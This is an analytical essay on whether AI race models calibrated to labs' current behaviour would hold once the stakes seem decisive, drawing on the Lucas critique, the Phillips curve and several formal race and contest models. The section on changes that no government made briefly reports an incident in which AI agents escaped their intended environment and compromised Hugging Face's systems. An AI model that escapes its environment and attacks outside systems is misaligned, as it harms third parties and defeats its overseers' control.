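# Will AI race models fitted to present behavior still hold when the stakes become decisive?

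## What the Lucas critique says and why it applies to AI races

The Lucas critique is an argument from macroeconomics about when a relationship found in past data will still hold. People act on what they expect to gain or lose, so a relationship that describes their behavior under one set of expectations can fail under another, even if it fit past data well. The American economist Robert Lucas made this argument in a 1976 paper against the statistical models governments then used to compare economic policies.

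Researchers build formal models of the competition between AI developers, and they often set the parameters from how developers behave today. Those developers may come to believe that transformative AI is close, meaning AI that affects the economy and power at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Their reasons to hurry and to be cautious would then change, and a model fitted to their earlier behavior might fail in the situation where people most want to use it.

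### AI race models and their calibration

An AI race model is a formal model in which rival firms or states each choose how fast and how safely to develop AI. The modeler has to specify who the players are, what each can choose, what each gains from every combination of choices, and what each knows when choosing.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a compact example with two firms. Each firm picks a development speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research or institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate slower than full speed. While the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end both their profits. This risk stays the same or rises as that firm moves further above the threshold. Until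 a disaster happens, each firm earns a profit of exp(αA − βB), where A is its own capability, B is its rival's, and α is larger than β, so its profit rises with its own progress and falls with its rival's. Both firms can see both capabilities and the threshold, except in a variant where progress stays hidden for a fixed time.

Solving such a model gives each player a decision rule, which maps what the player sees and expects to what it does. Fudenberg and Koh concentrate on two rules. Under racing, a firm develops at full speed in every situation. Under pacing, firms keep capability within the threshold that safety work can support, so two evenly matched firms at that threshold advance only as fast as it rises. Which rule can last depends on the payoffs and the danger. When the risk of disaster is low, only racing, of the two, is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing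 from it. When the risk is high, only pacing is, and at intermediate risk either can persist.

Calibration means setting a model's parameters so that its output matches observed data. In an invented example, an analyst records the percentages of their computing power, a and b, that Lab A and Lab B put into research on stronger models each quarter, and finds that a = 20 + 0.5b fits well. This equation is a reaction function, a decision rule that gives one actor's choice as a function of its rival's. If Lab B follows the same rule, both labs settle at 40 percent, because 20 plus half of 40 is 40. The analyst can also use the equation to predict that Lab A would drop to 30 percent if a treaty held Lab B to 20 percent.

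Actual calibrations can be based on less than that. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three labs and adjusts the reward for arriving early until each lab chooses to put 50 percent of its computing power into research. Gan imposes the 50 percent target and takes several others from a published scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan describes the targets as illustrative and does not claim to have estimated them from the labs' conduct.

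### The Phillips curve

The classic example of Lucas's argument is the Phillips curve (Ljungqvist, 2018, *Lucas Critique*). In 1958 the economist A. W. Phillips published a study of Britain from 1861 to 1957 in which wages tended to rise faster when unemployment was low. Economists came to interpret this pattern as a trade-off between unemployment and inflation.

Governments then tried to use it. Bryan (2013), in *The Great Inflation*, recounts how American policymakers of the 1960s believed that they could permanently lower unemployment by accepting modestly higher inflation. In 1964 inflation was about 1 percent and unemployment 5 percent, so the trade seemed reasonable. The Federal Reserve allowed the money supply to grow quickly.

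The Phillips curve's flaw was an unstated assumption. Friedman (1968), in *The Role of Monetary Policy*, pointed out that Phillips had described a world in which everyone expected stable prices and kept expecting them whatever happened. Friedman's counterexample was Brazil, where people had come to expect prices to rise by more than 75 percent a year. When the government brought inflation down to about 45 percent, unemployment jumped, because that rate was lower than people had expected and wages kept rising at a pace set by the earlier expectation.

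American expectations moved in the other direction. *Falling Behind the Curve* (Levin and Taylor 2009) collects surveys and financial data that show expected long-run inflation rising markedly from 1965 to 1969, leveling off in the mid-1970s and climbing steeply from 1977 to 1980. Once firms and workers built the higher inflation into their prices and wages, it no longer raised employment. By 1974 inflation was above 12 percent and unemployment above 7 percent. In the summer of 1980 they were about 14.5 and 7.5 percent.

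Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, worked out why the curve could look so solid beforehand. A seller sees the price of her own product go up. If it has risen relative to other prices, she should produce more, and if all prices are rising together she should not. She cannot tell which is happening, so she guesses from experience. Adding up all sellers, Lucas obtained a relation of this form:

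output = trend + sβ × (actual inflation − expected inflation)

β measures how readily sellers shift production toward times of good prices, which Lucas thought was fairly stable. The factor s = τ²/(σ² + τ²) is the share of unexpected price movement that comes from relative prices, where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level. As long as expected inflation and σ² stay constant, a plot of output against inflation will show a steady line with slope sβ. If the slope is 0.5 and people expect 1 percent inflation, then 3 percent inflation raises output 1 percent above trend. But if the government holds inflation at 3 percent until people expect it, the gain disappears. Erratic policy also raises σ², which lowers s and flattens the line. So both the position and the slope of the fitted curve depended on the policy it was supposed to guide.

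Textbook versions suggest more certainty than there is about how much of the 1970s this explains. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973 and 1974 and tripled after 1979, and Bryan adds that officials were working from estimates that overstated how much the economy could produce. *Criticizing the Lucas Critique* (Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, 2015) reports that Keynesian economists such as Alan Blinder, Lawrence Klein and Otto Eckstein doubted that changed behavior had caused inflation and unemployment to rise together, and that some tried to test for such a change. The episode is good evidence that a fitted relation can break when expectations change, but weaker evidence of how large the break will be.

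### Lucas's syllogism and its forerunners

Lucas argued that the equations of an economic model summarize how people decide, and that people's best decisions depend on the pattern of events they face, which includes government policy. Therefore "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models." Economists had been writing the next state of the economy as F(y, x, θ, ε), where y is the present state, x is the policy, ε is random shocks and θ is a set of behavioral parameters that they estimated once and then held fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule by which the government sets policy. To compare two rules, an economist needs to know how θ varies with λ, and data from a single rule alone are not enough to determine this. In this vocabulary, a regime is a period in which payoffs, beliefs and rules are stable enough for decision rules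 to stay the same.

Lucas largely exempted short-term forecasting from his critique. Models of the day tracked the next few quarters well, partly because forecasters kept adjusting them to recent errors, and Lucas expected them to improve. But he argued that this success had no bearing on whether the models could compare policies. Similarly, if a race model correctly predicts next year's spending by the AI labs, that is little evidence that it can predict what they would do in a different regime.

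Lucas acknowledged that his argument was not wholly new. Goutsmedt and colleagues trace it to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1938 criticized Jan Tinbergen's statistical work on business cycles. Frisch wanted "autonomous" relations, which would survive a change elsewhere in the system, and thought Tinbergen had found only quantities that happened to move together. Trygve Haavelmo took a similar view in 1944. In 1953, Jacob Marschak listed the structural changes that a government must take into account, including some that no government controls, such as a sudden change in people's attitudes. He expected policy to alter the structure only rarely. For AI, the changes that no government controls may matter more than those made by policy.

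### The argument applied to AI races

No published paper seems to apply the Lucas critique by name to AI race models. The nearest case is *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a model of taxes and incomes after automation, which concedes that its agents follow fixed rules and that this invites the critique. The concession names what is missing: the most powerful party would respond hardest to a new policy, and the model contains no beliefs about where AI is heading. For races, the argument has to come together from parts:

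1. Labs and governments choose their speed and their safety effort by decision rules, and the data record what those rules have produced.
2. The rules depend on what the actors think they stand to gain and lose. A large part of this is the perceived prize, which is what an actor believes it gains by winning the race rather than losing it.
3. The data so far come mostly from a regime in which falling behind costs a lab money and standing but leaves it able to catch up.
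4. At some level of AI capability, the decisive threshold, actors will believe that being first, or a disaster, would settle the outcome.
5. Such a belief changes the perceived payoffs by a large amount.
6. Therefore decision rules fitted to data from before the threshold need not hold near it or beyond it, and a close fit to those data does not show that they will.

The invented reaction function, a = 20 + 0.5b, can be derived from Lab A's incentives. Suppose another point of research is worth m + Wb to Lab A, where m is the ordinary commercial return and W is how much more a point is worth for each point the rival spends, since falling behind would forfeit the prize. Another point also has a downside of ca, where c reflects lost customer revenue and the danger of moving fast. Lab A stops where the gain equals the downside, at a = (m + Wb)/c. The fitted line is this formula with m = 20,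 W = 0.5 and c = 1. If both labs come to see the prize as 50 percent larger, W rises to 0.75, the rule becomes a = 20 + 0.75b, and the labs settle at 80 percent. If they instead come to fear speed twice as much, c rises to 2 and they settle at about 13 percent. An analyst who kept the old line would forecast 40 percent in both cases. The critique is a reason to distrust that forecast, but it does not by itself give a reason to expect faster racing rather than slower.

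The premises are not equally secure. The second requires only that labs respond to what they think is at stake, even if they optimize imperfectly, which is hard to deny for companies that spend on this scale. The third is the easiest to dispute. If the heads of some labs have long believed that the first to reach a certain capability takes everything, then present data already include behavior under decisive stakes, and the coming change in behavior will be smaller than the argument implies. The fourth is a conjecture about what people will believe, and actors could reach that belief at different times or never share it.

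A sudden change in behavior does not necessarily mean that the rule has changed, either. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing rule, two firms that are level go at full speed below the safety threshold and slow down when they reach it. An observer would see a sharp break even though the payoffs and the rule stayed the same, because the earlier data did not cover behavior at the threshold. A line fitted to that data would also fail to predict the slowdown, but a better description of the existing rule would fix this. The Lucas critique applies when the profit parameters, the danger, or the firms' beliefs about them change, and the rule changes as a result.

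### When no government has changed anything

In Lucas's examples, a government changes a policy rule, so an analyst knows when the change happened, can read the new rule, and has some idea of what people now expect. Lucas thought an outside observer could predict the public's response only when both shared a view of what had changed, and he saw no hope of forecasting the effects of improvised measures. In an AI race, a handful of companies may come to see the payoffs differently without any policy change or announcement.

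The logic of the critique still covers this case. *The Importance of Social and Government Learning in Ex Ante Policy Evaluation* (2019) points out that unstable parameters are a problem for any statistical model of economic life, and that things other than an announced policy can cause them. In August 2026, for example, an accident and the way people interpreted it changed the behavior of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Its AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported, OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier-model development, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

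A fitted model may still hold after small changes. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) repeats an argument by the economists Eric Leeper and Tao Zha that, when a policy moves only a little, the public can take a long time to notice, and the old relations remain usable in the meantime. *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024) draws the line by whether people see an event as a disturbance within a stable regime or as a change that calls for new decision rules. A new AI model that beats its predecessor by a few points on a test would probably count as a disturbance. Proof that a rival's systems can do most of its research would be harder to treat as one. A gradual drift of opinion falls between these cases, and a frequently refitted model could follow it for a while, as the forecasters of the 1970s followed the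 drift they faced.

Races also differ from Lucas's economy because a household takes government policy as given, whereas each lab is a large part of the other's environment. In the invented example, if only Lab A revises its view of the prize, it follows a = 20 + 0.75b while Lab B keeps to b = 20 + 0.5a. Lab A ends at 56 percent and Lab B at 48. Lab B has risen 8 points in response to Lab A, although its own view of the prize and its response rule are unchanged.

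Policy could also change, in which case the critique applies in its original form. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary set of safety controls and audits. Gan predicts that the accord will not slow the race, because it doesn't change what each lab gains by speeding up. This prediction comes from the labs' incentives in the model, and a modeler with only a line fitted to past conduct could not make or dispute it.

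### Stakes, beliefs and players

"The stakes will rise" can refer to several changes that can occur separately. One is a change in what would actually happen to the winner and the loser. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two rival countries, represents these stakes with a separate parameter, W, between 0 and 1. A country that wins safely receives 1, and one that loses safely receives 1 − W, so second place is as good as first when W = 0 and worth nothing when W = 1.

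Actors respond to their estimate of W, which can be wrong or late. W might rise for years without changing their behavior, or a false alarm might make them speed up sharply. Lucas's paper illustrates how much belief alone can matter. It compares how a tax credit affects business investment when firms think the credit is permanent and when they think it will soon lapse. Under Lucas's assumptions, the same credit has about seven times the effect when firms expect it to lapse, because they hurry to invest while it lasts. Because beliefs can be wrong, we also can't safely infer the payoffs of an AI race from how labs behave. AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes people who are racing from incentives that actually form a race. Labs working at full speed show what their leaders believe about the incentives, but those beliefs may be mistaken.

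The players can also change. A merger, a new entrant or a government takeover of a national project changes whose decision rules the modeler needs. In Gan's calibration, labs put 11 percent of their computing power into research when there are two of them and 50 percent when there are three. A ministry of defense that took over a lab's decisions would bring its own aims and view of the rival, and the lab's earlier conduct might be little help in predicting either.

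### Sleepwalk bias

Forecasters outside economics make a related mistake, which is to assume that people will not respond to a danger they can see. The philosopher Stefan Schubert called this "sleepwalk bias" in 2016. Examples include Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert a revolution, predictions that the world would run short of resources, and fears about the year-2000 computer bug, which programmers spent years repairing. Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it, and people confuse warnings about what will happen unless someone acts with predictions of what will happen.

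A race model with fixed decision rules has this bias built in, because its labs follow the same rule however close disaster comes. The Lucas critique implies only that behavior may change, while Schubert's idea also implies that forecasts of catastrophe will tend to be too gloomy.

Schubert acknowledged that people do sometimes sleepwalk into disaster, and are more likely to when they cannot see it in time or cannot act once they have seen it. Schubert added that other considerations may outweigh the bias, and that researchers who study extreme risks may already have corrected for it, or overcorrected. Schubert also warned against relaxing efforts because of the bias, since those efforts avert the disasters. The examples may also be unrepresentative. Some people correctly warned of the collapse of major fisheries and the Second World War, and nobody has taken a fair sample of warnings and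 counted how they turned out.

A further difficulty in a race is that the danger a lab sees most clearly may be its rival's victory. A lab that recognizes this danger speeds up, so two labs that are both fully alert may still raise the risk of the disaster that neither wants.

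## Finding which parameters would change with the stakes

Anyone building or judging an AI race model can start by listing everything the model holds fixed and asking whether each item would change if the perceived prize became much larger. The list should include assumptions that have no symbol, such as the number of players or the idea that firms rather than governments make the decisions. A table in Gan provides part of this list and marks each parameter as a scenario target, an assumption or the product of a fit. Those labels show where each number came from, but a modeler who takes the Lucas critique seriously would add a column for whether the number would hold as the stakes rise.

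### What is likely to hold and what is likely to move

Physical and technical limits are the safest things to hold fixed, at least over short periods. A lab still has to wait for a chip factory to be built, however much higher the stakes become. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that it takes about half a year to buy tens of thousands of chips, one to two years to construct a data center, and four to five years to build a cutting-edge chip factory. A model of the next six months can therefore treat chip supply as given, but a model of the next five years has to include the extra factories that a larger prize could pay for by then.

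Waiting times can shrink too. The AI company xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI thinks political will and large upfront spending could shorten other projects, though it has little evidence on how much. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt of power at 1 to 3.6 years. The scarce input also changes. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the main shortage until early 2025 was in advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory. The shortage then moved to the memory itself, where it should last through 2027, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix. A supply limit fitted to the packaging shortage would have been wrong within a year.

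Economists usually treat preferences as parameters that last. That is reasonable for a household's taste for saving, but less so for an organization whose leaders, owners and staff change. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings, and that the latest version no longer mentioned safety. OpenAI replied that the new wording served the same goal, and a mission statement is weak evidence of what a company would give up for safety. A more common problem is that a fitted preference may really be a belief. A lab that seems to put little weight on disaster may dread it but think it unlikely. New evidence of danger would quickly change that lab's behavior, but would hardly affect a lab that did not care about disaster.

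Beliefs are the least stable inputs, and beliefs about rivals can matter as much as beliefs about the prize. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the first atomic bomb, which the United States hurried to build partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later wrote that he would not have helped if he had known the Germans would fail. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats the harm from losing control of a superintelligent system, the parameter that matters most to its results, as an objective number in its model. It then argues from expert statements, polls and new government safety institutes that the harm people perceive has risen since 2023.

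Lucas's warning was about decision rules, which a modeler should expect to change whenever the payoffs or beliefs behind them do. Gan's sensitivity checks show what can go wrong when a model holds behavior fixed instead. They vary the length of the "takeoff" period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists. One parameter sets how much a head start improves a lab's odds. If the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months and labs must still put 50 percent of their computing power into research, no value of that parameter fits. If Gan keeps the parameter at its original value and lets the research share change, the model has a solution, and the race is faster.

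A company can change a rule even after writing it down. Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes it, committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that Anthropic reasoned, in part, that one company's promises made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The tightening race seems to have led Anthropic to drop the rule, although Anthropic (2026) also attributed the revision to more than two years of learning what worked. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026.

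Other written rules would apply only near the decisive threshold, so present behavior can't show whether anyone would follow them. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. For years, a clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. Willison (2026) noted that this clause appeared to end in April 2026. A modeler who had treated it as a fixed part of the payoffs at the threshold would have been wrong before anyone reached that threshold.

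Behavior can also change while every parameter stays the same if a model has more than one equilibrium, as Fudenberg and Koh's does at intermediate risk. The formulas in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* give a numerical example. Suppose two evenly matched countries are in a winner-takes-all race, racing brings a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and a country that races while the other pauses wins 82 percent of the time. A mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable if each country considers catastrophe about 1.6 to 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. If both put this ratio at three, they could be pausing or racing, and a treaty or a scare might move them from one to the other. If the value of winning then doubles while catastrophe seems no worse than before, the ratio falls to 1.5 and only the mutual race remains stable, so larger stakes can remove the equilibrium that produced the data.

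The set of players is stable in ordinary times but could change abruptly near the point where the stakes become decisive. A government has little reason to take over a software company's decisions while companies are competing for market share, but much more reason once it thinks the winner will gain military dominance. A government that took over would face the same physical limits as the company, even if little else stayed the same.

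### A contest between two labs

A small model shows how these differences affect a forecast. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, defines a contest by its players, the efforts they can make, the prize, the cost of effort, and a function that turns efforts into chances of winning. In the simplest version, Lab 1 spends x1 and Lab 2 spends x2, and Lab 1 wins with probability x1/(x1 + x2). A lab that spends twice as much as its rival wins two times in three. If both labs value winning at V and each unit of effort costs 1, Lab 1's expected payoff is:

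V·x1/(x1 + x2) − x1

A little more spending raises Lab 1's chance of winning at the rate x2/(x1 + x2)². Lab 1 should keep adding effort until the value of that improvement has fallen to the cost of 1:

V·x2/(x1 + x2)² = 1

x1 + x2 = √(V·x2)

x1 = √(V·x2) − x2

The last line is Lab 1's best reply, the spending that maximizes its payoff given what Lab 2 spends. If Lab 2 spends more than V, Lab 1 should spend nothing. Lab 2 has the same rule with the labels swapped. When both spend the same amount x, the second line becomes 2x = √(V·x), so the equilibrium is x = V/4.

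Suppose V = 40, so that each lab spends 10. Each spends this much only because the other is competing, yet the slope of the best reply, ½√(V/x2) − 1, is exactly 0 at this point. When a rival spends more, a lab has some reason to keep up and some reason to give up, and at equal spending the two cancel. If Lab 2's spending varies between 9 and 11 for unrelated reasons, Lab 1's best reply stays between 9.97 and 10. An analyst who plotted one lab's spending against the other's would find a nearly flat line and wrongly conclude that the labs ignore each other.

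If both labs come to value the prize at 160, the best reply to 10 becomes √1600 − 10 = 30. The slope there is 1, so an extra unit of spending from one lab would draw an extra unit from the other. If each lab keeps replying to the other's last move, spending rises from 10 to 30, then to 39.3, and settles at 40, where the slope is 0 again. An analyst who arrived at this stage would find another flat line, four times as high as the old one.

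The first flat line is a reduced-form calibration, which fits observed behavior without modeling the reasons for it. It matches every year in the sample and would also correctly predict the effect of a small change in a rival's budget. For a prize of 160, it predicts 10.

A structural calibration fits the preferences, beliefs and constraints from which behavior is then derived. An analyst who assumes the contest model and sees spending of 10 can infer a perceived prize of V = 40. *Testing for Monotone Equilibrium Strategies in Games of Incomplete Information* (2026) notes that outsiders studying such a contest usually observe the efforts but not what the prize is worth to each player. The inferred prize depends on the assumed form of the contest. In Corchón's more general formula, spending also depends on how strongly effort affects the odds, and if that effect is half as strong, spending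 of 10 implies a prize of 80. This ambiguity doesn't affect the forecast here, because a fourfold rise in the prize takes spending from 10 to 40 in both versions. But the analyst needs information beyond the old data to know that the prize will rise fourfold.

A regression could have given the right answer without a theory of contests. Suppose the prize had been 20, 40 and 60 in different years and someone had measured it. Spending would have been 5, 10 and 15, and a straight line through those points predicts spending of 40 when the prize is 160. The Lucas critique does not apply to this regression, because the regression includes the variable that changes. The data would be hard to get for AI labs, because V is an opinion held by a few executives and may not have varied much until now.

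The regression can also be wrong if neither lab can spend more than 25 because its suppliers have no more chips to sell. The limit has no effect while the prize is below 100, so data from years with prizes of 20 to 60 don't show it. At a prize of 160, each lab would spend 40 without the limit but can spend only 25. The regression still predicts 40, which is 15 too high, and the flat line is 15 too low.

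| Method | Forecast for V = 160, no cap | Forecast for V = 160, cap of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat reaction function | 10 | 10 |
| Contest model that keeps V = 40 | 10 | 10 |
| Regression of spending on measured V | 40 | 40 |
| Contest model with the new V | 40 | 40 |
| Contest model with the new V and the cap | 40 | 25 |
| What the labs actually spend | 40 | 25 |

Because of the cap, any prize above 100 leads to spending of 25, so a forecaster who is confident that the prize will be enormous does not need to know its exact size. Gan's model has a similar ceiling. When the prize makes up a quarter of what the industry stands to gain, labs put about 8 percent of their computing power into research. They put in 50 percent when it makes up half, and 95 percent when it makes up three quarters. The remaining 5 percent is fixed for safety, so a larger prize could not increase that share. At very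 high stakes, a forecast may depend less on what labs want than on what resources they can get, so the physical limits deserve the most careful measurement.

Whether the cap shows up depends on whether the analyst measures spending or computing power. Suppliers who cannot make more chips may charge more for them. With unit cost c, each lab wants V/(4c) units, so when V = 160 the price has to rise to 1.6 before each lab wants only 25. The cost of effort, which looked like a technical constant, therefore rises with the prize. Each lab then pays 40 for its 25 units. The regression would correctly predict that spending but not the amount of computing power, which determines how fast AI advances.

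The same contest can represent a change of players. If the cap is removed and a government that values victory at 160 takes over Lab 1, while Lab 2 still values it at 40, Lab 1 spends 25.6 and Lab 2 cuts its spending from 10 to 6.4 because it is badly outmatched. In the earlier invented example with linear reaction functions, a lab whose view of the prize stayed the same spent more when its rival did. Because the response goes in opposite directions in the two models, the modeler's list should include the form of the contest as well as its parameters. The number of players also matters. If a third lab joins and all three value the prize at 40, each spends 8.9 instead of 10, although the total rises from 20 to 26.7. In Gan's baseline, by contrast, each lab goes faster when another joins.

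### An early race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) set out one of the first formal AI race models, and later authors still build on it. It has few enough parameters to sort all of them by whether they would change with the stakes. Each of n teams has a capability drawn uniformly between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 to 1. A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as disaster.

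The simplest case is one in which no team knows any capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount δ, its chance of winning rises by δ/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s·e, since every team has chosen the same s, so the gain is δ·s·e/μ. The cost is an extra risk δ of disaster whenever the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it comes to δ/n. The two are equal when:

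s = μ/(e·n)

If this is above 1, teams choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve two other cases, in which each team knows only its own capability or everyone knows everyone's. Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What teams know about capabilities | Disaster if e = 0.5 | Disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 50% |
| Their own only | 56% | 67% |
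| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The safety level s is a decision rule, so a modeler should not assume it stays the same from one regime to another. An analyst who watched two ignorant teams with e = 0.5 would always see perfect safety and might mistake it for a fixed commitment. The same teams would halve their safety if e rose to 1.

μ measures how much capability counts compared with cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues regard it as largely determined by the technology, and a larger prize would not change it directly. It is the best candidate for a fixed parameter in their model. Even so, the technology near the decisive threshold will differ from today's, and skipping safety work could then save much more time or much less. A parameter that does not respond to the stakes can still change in the same months that they do.

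Enmity, e, is harder to classify because it is a ratio. In a team's own units, before payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, e is the gap between winning and losing to a rival divided by the gap between winning and disaster. Suppose winning is worth 10, a rival's success 5 and disaster 0, so e is 0.5. If all three values become ten times larger, e is still 0.5 and nobody behaves differently. If only the value of winning rises, to 100, e becomes 0.95, and the risk of disaster for two ignorant teams rises from 0 to 47 percent. If instead disaster seems far worse, at −40, e falls to 0.1 and the race becomes safer. "Higher stakes" is therefore too vague an input for this model, and the modeler has to decide which payoffs changed.

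A policymaker could estimate e by asking how much risk of disaster a team would accept to avoid losing. A team facing certain defeat by a safe rival expects a payoff of 1 − e, so it would accept any risk of disaster below e in exchange for otherwise certain victory. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable, which corresponds to an e of at least 0.1. Armstrong and colleagues left out values above 1, which would describe teams that prefer disaster to a rival's victory. They also thought people could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. A merger would lower n as well, so it isn't safe to assume that either e or n will stay fixed. In a later model, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, hostility between states affects when they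 deploy as well as how careful they are. A moderately hostile state that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, but a more hostile one might not wait.

Labs and governments choose how much information to reveal. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect that states may become more secretive as the rewards of advanced AI become clearer, as they did with nuclear weapons. A model fitted while labs publish their results could therefore have the wrong information case at the threshold, as well as the wrong e.

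Secrecy could make a race more or less dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, while Emery-Xu and colleagues add a parameter for decisiveness, which sets how much a small lead improves a state's chances. In their model, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. When it is lower, openness helps, because states often discover that they are far apart in capability and compete less. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology refines an existing one, and low when success requires searching through many ideas. Decisiveness therefore depends on the technology, but it could still change if the last steps to transformative AI require a different kind of research from the earlier steps.

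## Choosing between fitting behavior and fitting the reasons for it

Once a modeler knows which parameters could move, they then choose between a reduced-form calibration, which fits the labs' behavior directly, and a structural one, which fits the reasons for that behavior. Lucas's argument seems to favor the structural approach, but in later macroeconomic tests, some relations fitted directly to behavior appeared to hold through a large change of policy, and some models built to survive such a change failed.

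### What each approach assumes and can answer

A reduced-form calibration requires a record of what labs did and in what circumstances. It rests on the assumption that whatever produced past behavior will keep working in the same way, and modelers can use it to answer questions about similar circumstances. A structural calibration requires the same record plus assumptions about things the record does not show, such as the form of the payoffs, what each lab believes, and how well it chooses. The modeler can then change one of these inputs and solve the model again to forecast behavior in circumstances that nobody has seen, but the forecast is only as good as the added assumptions.

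Economists once called a relation "structural" for a given class of changes if it stayed the same under all of them. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, credits the clearest statement of this definition to a 1962 paper by Leonid Hurwicz. An equation can therefore be structural for one question and not for another. A fitted reaction function may be structural for a 5 percent change in a rival's budget, while an elaborate model of a lab's preferences may not be structural for a government takeover. Today the word usually means that a model has explicit economic formulas, which doesn't guarantee that its relations would stay the same under any particular change.

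Those formulas have caused much of the trouble with structural work. Heckman describes estimates that varied widely with the assumed formula, including some absurd ones for how taxes and wages affect labor supply. In 1986 Robert LaLonde compared estimates from standard methods with the results of a job-training experiment, and many economists concluded that the methods could not reproduce those results. Heckman and Joseph Hotz replied in 1989 that many such comparisons had skipped a basic check of whether the models fitted the data from before the program. The models that passed this check came close to the experimental results.

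A race modeler can run a similar check by testing whether the model reproduces episodes that were not used to fit it. The check can eliminate bad models, but passing it is weaker evidence for a model than it was in job training, where an experiment later showed which models were right.

### Marschak's maxim

In 1953, Jacob Marschak proposed a middle course in which a modeler includes only as much structure as the question requires. Heckman calls this Marschak's maxim. Many questions depend on a combination of parameters, and the combination is often much easier to estimate than its parts.

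A fitted trend may be enough to forecast how much computing power an invented Lab A will buy next year if little else changes. The trend can't show what a 10 percent tax on AI chips would do, but past price changes might. If chip prices have risen and fallen for reasons unrelated to Lab A, and it bought 5 percent less whenever they rose by 10 percent, the forecast is a 5 percent cut, because the tax raises the lab's costs as much as a 10 percent price rise would. The analyst doesn't have to know how large Lab A thinks the prize is, or when it expects transformative AI. The forecast requires only that the lab responds to the total cost and expects the tax to last about as long as it expected the price rises to last.

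The third question is what Lab A would buy if its leaders came to believe that second place was worthless. The analyst can't predict this from how the lab responded to past price changes, because those responses reflect its old view of second place. The analyst now has to model the prize, though some details may still not matter. In the contest between two labs, the effect of a fourfold rise in the prize did not depend on how strongly effort affected the odds of winning.

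A reduced form has advantages when the question stays inside the observed regime. It makes fewer assumptions that could be wrong, and other people can more easily replicate it and test its sensitivity. A structural model of Lab A's beliefs would add nothing to next year's trend forecast and could make it worse, since an error in the modeled beliefs would carry over into the forecast. Leeper and Zha's argument about modest policy changes extends the case for reduced forms to small departures from the regime.

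### How much the critique has mattered in macroeconomics

Macroeconomists have a natural test of the Lucas critique in the Federal Reserve's policy change of October 1979. Under its new chairman, Paul Volcker, the Fed changed how it set monetary policy and went on to respond much more strongly to inflation. If the critique matters in practice, equations fitted to inflation and output data from before that date should have different coefficients when refitted to later data.

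For a long time, few researchers found clear evidence of this. *An empirical critique of the Lucas critique* (2000) pooled the existing studies and found that support for the critique disappeared once the paper discounted models with questionable specifications.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are “Deep” Parameters Stable?*, compared two types of model on quarterly American data from 1966 to 1997. The backward-looking type, in which inflation and output depend on their own past values, is the type Lucas warned against. The forward-looking type assumes that people form rational expectations about the future, so it should cope better with a change of policy. Estrella and Fuhrer fitted each model with one set of coefficients for the whole period, then with separate sets before and after October 1979. Using separate sets did not significantly improve the backward-looking model's fit. If its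 coefficients had never changed, a difference as large as the observed one would still turn up 35 percent of the time. The corresponding figure was 0.15 percent for one version of the forward-looking model and practically zero for a simpler version.

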